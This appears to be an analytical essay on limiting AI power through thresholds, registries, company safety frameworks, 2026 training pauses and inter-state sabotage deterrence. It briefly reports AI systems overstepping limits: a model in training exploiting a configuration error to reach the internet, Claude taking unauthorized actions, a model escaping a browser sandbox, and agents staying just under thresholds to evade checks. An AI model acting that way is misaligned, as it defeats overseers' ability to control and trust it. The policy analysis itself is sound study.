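Tomašev and colleagues expect capable agents to learn any fixed threshold and stay just below it, for example by spacing out their transactions. They recommend that overseers keep changing the triggers and keep them secret, as some auditors do. Wolitzky's model of disputed claims supports the opposite approach, because in that model a responder enforces a limit only if the claimant can see the count.

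The two recommendations suit different enforcers. Software that refuses payments can act on a secret trigger because it does not weigh whether each refusal is worthwhile. Managers who have to shut down a profitable system may find reasons to ignore a warning that nobody else has seen. Publishing the total would make that harder, because outsiders would see it too. It does not matter that the agents know the limit if a holding just below it is tolerable.

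### Cost, privacy and competition

Safety checks like these make an agent slower and more expensive, so careful owners may lose business to careless ones. Tomašev and colleagues reply that certified agents could charge higher prices, though they admit that costs and risks are often hard to estimate beforehand. Customers will pay more for a certified agent if they expect to suffer when something goes wrong. If the harm would fall on strangers, customers have little reason to pay more unless the law requires it or insurers charge more for uncertified agents.

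Privacy is a stronger objection to registries. A directory that links every agent to its owner could reveal what people buy, whom they deal with and what they are willing to pay. Tomašev and colleagues suggest zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without disclosing the facts behind it. An agent could prove that it can afford a purchase without revealing its budget. Similarly, an owner might prove that all its agents together hold less than $20,000.

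Such a proof covers only the accounts that the owner includes. The technique can also make it hard for observers to link an agent's dealings over time, which protects people from being tracked but prevents anyone from keeping a running total. Some authority would need to be able to link them, perhaps only with a court order. That authority would be worth capturing, and *Distributional AGI Safety* warns that powerful people, or the AI systems themselves, could use such central controls for their own purposes.

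Limits may also weaken competition, because a new company may be unable to afford the compliance department that a large one can. Tomašev and his co-authors want lighter reporting duties for small firms. But lighter duties give a large owner a reason to split its business into small firms, so regulators would again have to count firms with the same controller together.

Competition between countries makes AI hard to limit, because a government that does so gives up some of AI's benefits. Kulveit and colleagues point out that the more value a rule sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get around it, and that the most powerful economies might end up being those where people have the least influence. They therefore regard limits on AI influence mostly as stopgaps. The Beijing statement proposes admitting countries to global markets only if an international audit finds that their rules meet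 a common standard. The EU can already do a little of this alone, because its AI Act covers foreign developers that offer their models in Europe. Those developers have a reason to comply while they want European customers, but one that keeps its most capable system for its own use has less reason to.

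## Advance commitments to pause or sabotage AI projects

Competition discourages companies from limiting their AI systems, but some developers promised years ago to stop work if a model became too dangerous. In 2026, these promises became hard to keep. Governments could make a harsher commitment to sabotage a rival country's AI project before it succeeds. Some strategists think the leading powers already deter each other this way.

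### How a safety framework works

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy that ties stated capability levels to required safeguards or pauses. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches the Critical threshold for cyberattacks if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

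OpenAI first runs automated tests, having chosen in advance which scores count as warning signs. An internal Safety Advisory Group reads the results and can ask for more thorough checks, such as trials by outside experts. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it must also have them during development, and it must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

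The tests measure a model's total ability, so a series of small upgrades would eventually reach the threshold. In this respect, the framework is an aggregate trigger. But the tests cover only updates that have a plausible chance of reaching a threshold, and OpenAI decides which ones do.

With a framework, a company is trying to bind its own future managers, who may be tempted to continue, rather than threaten an opponent. Suppose a pause would lose the company $3 billion in sales and prevent $1 billion of harm to the company itself. Its managers will pause only if breaking the promise would lose the company more than $2 billion on top of that harm, perhaps because customers and staff would leave. In Maass's model, this additional loss is k, the penalty for failing to respond. A company can reduce the penalty by rewriting the promise before having to break it.

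OpenAI's framework gives the company other ways to avoid its commitments. The advisory group only makes recommendations, and the company's leaders decide, with oversight from a board committee. OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones. It would have to admit this publicly, remain more protective than the competitor and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 post, says the framework doesn't specify how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work, and concludes that it "isn't much of a commitment".

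### Anthropic's withdrawn pledge

Anthropic made a stronger promise in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level.

Anthropic dropped this pledge in February 2026. Semafor reports that a board member contrasted the new, more flexible policy with "tying [ourselves] to the mast". An executive told Time that it didn't make sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, which is when pausing would most hurt its competitive position.

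Anthropic also changed its rules more often. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists three revisions in the first two years, then five between February and July 2026. Some may have been improvements, but outsiders cannot easily rely on a promise that changes every month or two.

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that from now on "there are no commitments, only statements of intent." He thought the earlier promises had been useful because Anthropic treated breaking them as a serious matter, even though it had reserved the right to change them. Supporters of frameworks can answer that the frameworks were also meant to show lawmakers what was practical. GovAI notes that laws in California, New York and the European Union have built on them. A promise can influence the law in this way even if the company later abandons it.

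### OpenAI's first Critical model

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, a model still in development. It stopped Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, but let other work continue.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September. In one expert-led test, Astra had broken out of a well-protected web browser and run commands on the computer underneath. OpenAI began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, initially reserving the most advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers. It also warned that the new safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports.

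OpenAI can argue that it kept its promise. It restricted work on Astra as soon as it suspected a Critical rating, and it had described the safeguards such a model needed by the time it confirmed the rating. But some training continued while the rating was in doubt. The framework requires extra safeguards for a model that OpenAI expects to become Critical, but it is unclear whether the commitment to halt applies before OpenAI confirms the rating.

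In 2025, OpenAI also expected to update the framework before any model reached this level. Eleven days after the first warning about Astra, it was still promising to do so. The episode shows that the threshold led to real work on safeguards. It is weaker evidence that the commitment to halt would constrain the company, because OpenAI itself interpreted the rule, chose the safeguards and judged whether they were good enough.

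### Required and discretionary pauses

Several other pauses in 2026 followed incidents, for which OpenAI's framework had a weaker rule. If OpenAI found evidence that safeguards were not working, it had to check the evidence and review the safeguards, but it did not have to stop training.

| Step in 2026 | Reason | Did an earlier rule require it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's two-week training pause, announced in August | The Hugging Face attack | No, only a review |
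| Extra controls on Astra | Possible Critical rating | Yes, but OpenAI chose the controls |
| Limits on Astra's cyber functions at release | Confirmed Critical rating | Adequate safeguards, but not these particular limits |
| Anthropic's summer training pause | Unauthorised actions by Claude | Not under the old pledge, which was gone |
| OpenAI's September pause | A model in training reached the internet | No, only a review |
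| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal tests | Only if OpenAI judged the safeguards inadequate |
| Anthropic's delay until January | A wish for stronger safeguards | No published rule set this delay |

The August pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, on the latest models OpenAI intended to release. OpenAI held back its largest planned run until 28 August. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), ongoing monitoring takes roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models.

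In September, a model in training exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use involving its most capable models. The Wall Street Journal reported that it also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in tests. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company holds models back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

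Anthropic at first insisted, in mid-August, that its safety measures were good enough to continue without slowing down, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports. About two weeks later, it disclosed its own pause. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams. Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before it could return to its old work.

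On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay in pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the next model would wait until at least January. Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). He said that no safety incident had caused it and that Anthropic would extend it if security had not improved enough by January. But *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that smaller research projects continued and would make up some of the lost time.

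These pauses are evidence that competing companies will sometimes slow down voluntarily. But they were partial, and each company could decide when to resume, so a competitor cannot rely on such a pause when planning its own. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI complained of this problem after its own pause, saying that it had put itself at a competitive disadvantage without knowing whether other companies applied comparable standards.

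A smaller commitment may be easier to keep. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI told staff to pause any activity that triggered a top-priority alert unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. Fortune (2026) calls this pause automatic, but OpenAI says staff are expected to impose it. During the September incident, the monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Stopping one run loses far less than halting a whole model, so staff have less reason to look for an exception.

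### Outside enforcement

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act gives frameworks some legal force. It requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. But a developer may change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The fine is also small for a company like Anthropic, which raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public in November 2026.

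Illinois has an audit law for AI developers. Audits can reveal that a company broke its own rules, but they offer less protection if the company can relax those rules first.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September, also provides for outside auditors, along with internal controls and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and courts cannot enforce it. Ignoring it may still embarrass a company, but a government that relies on embarrassment has to find out about the breach and be willing to publicise it.

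In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asks for legislation instead. He proposes risk assessments, testing and audits, independent evaluators working inside companies, speed limits to prevent AI from fully automating its own improvement, and controls on the overall pace of development. UA.News reports that under his plan, a regulator could ban the release of a model that was too dangerous. The decision would then no longer rest only with the company that loses money by stopping.

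OpenAI's leaders responded the same day by proposing to limit how far AI may exceed human abilities and to raise the limits as safety methods improve. They prefer to measure ability using perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next part of a text, together with other tests. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that companies' scores are hard to compare and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published scores, which come from its internal code. OpenAI did not say how the limits would be enforced. As of early December 2026, both plans were still proposals.

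### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, expect voluntary halts between countries to fail. They argue that armed forces want the same capabilities that would trigger a halt, such as hacking, and that each country would suspect the others of continuing in secret.

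Hendrycks and colleagues think countries will threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects. A country racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks, would endanger every other country if it lost control of the system and may be able to dominate them if it kept control. Its rivals therefore have reason to disable the project in either case, and a government that expects this has less reason to start. Hendrycks and colleagues call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the mutual assured destruction that deterred nuclear war, and believe it already describes relations between the leading AI powers.

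Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of escalation that begins with spying on developers, followed by covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run or making chips fail more often. A state could then openly attack data centres or their power supply, first with cyberattacks and later with missiles. At the top of the ladder, it would threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI. They want governments to make this ladder known, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that rivals do not attack ordinary AI services by mistake.

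Sabotage is mainly a form of denial, because it stops the project from working. This makes it a more believable threat than starting a war over an AI project. But the victim may learn nothing from covert sabotage. Training runs are unpredictable, which Hendrycks and colleagues regard as useful cover for an attack, but a government that blames a disappointing model on a software bug will try again.

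Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010, is a historical example of covert sabotage. Iran had far more centrifuges a few years later, so Stuxnet is better evidence that sabotage can delay a programme than that it can deter a state from pursuing one.

### Where to draw the line

A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but AI research can speed up gradually. If a country's research became 5 per cent faster every month, its rivals might never consider a single month's gain worth risking a war over, yet after two years the research would be more than three times as fast. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney raised this lack of a clear line in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025). David Abecassis, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that governments would need to draw the line well before the dangerous point.

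Hendrycks and colleagues draw a line between present-day research, in which AI assists people, and an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop their successors with no human involvement. They expect spying and inspections to show which projects are approaching such a recursion. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja later defended MAIM against its critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025).

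Under Fearon's model, this line makes sense if full automation would suddenly speed up research and so shift the balance of power. But the change from assistance to full automation may be gradual. If Anthropic's index showed the share of research led by Claude rising from about a quarter to 60 per cent and then 90 per cent, with people approving the remaining decisions as a formality, governments could disagree for months about whether the company had crossed the line.

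OpenAI's framework sets a more measurable threshold. A model counts as Critical for self-improvement if it helps produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. This would give governments a number to argue about, but only after development had already sped up. If confirming the change took three months, the developer would by then have made fifteen months of progress at the 2024 rate. At the tenfold acceleration that Hendrycks and colleagues consider possible, six months of uncertainty would allow five years of progress.

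An earlier line would leave more time but would also cover more harmless research. Rivals would then have to threaten sabotage over projects that might never become dangerous, which is harder to justify and more likely to start an unnecessary conflict. Inspections could reduce mistakes if the inspected country did not fear, as Iran does, that they would help its enemies choose targets.

### Capabilities and holdings

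Safety frameworks limit what developers may build or release, and MAIM is supposed to limit what states attempt. Neither limits the money, access or number of running copies an AI system may have.

OpenAI's framework comes closest in a category called Autonomous Replication and Adaptation, which covers a model's ability to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire resources. The 2025 version listed this category only as a subject for research and set no threshold that required a halt. Even with a threshold, OpenAI would test whether a model could acquire resources rather than track what it had acquired.

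The framework is also poorly suited to slow accumulation of power. OpenAI fully tracks a danger only if its severe harm would be immediate or have no feasible remedy. A gradual transfer of influence would not meet the first condition, and might meet the second only after people had become too dependent to reverse it.

Some pauses do restrict holdings for a while. When OpenAI stopped its most capable models from using tools in September, it reduced what they could access. But Anthropic's delay applied to a future model and did not reduce the number of Claude agents already at work.

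Hendrycks and colleagues also recognise the danger of gradual dependence, in which people lose control through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions". Sabotage is a poor answer to this because there may be no single project to attack, and the government considering an attack may itself depend on similar systems.
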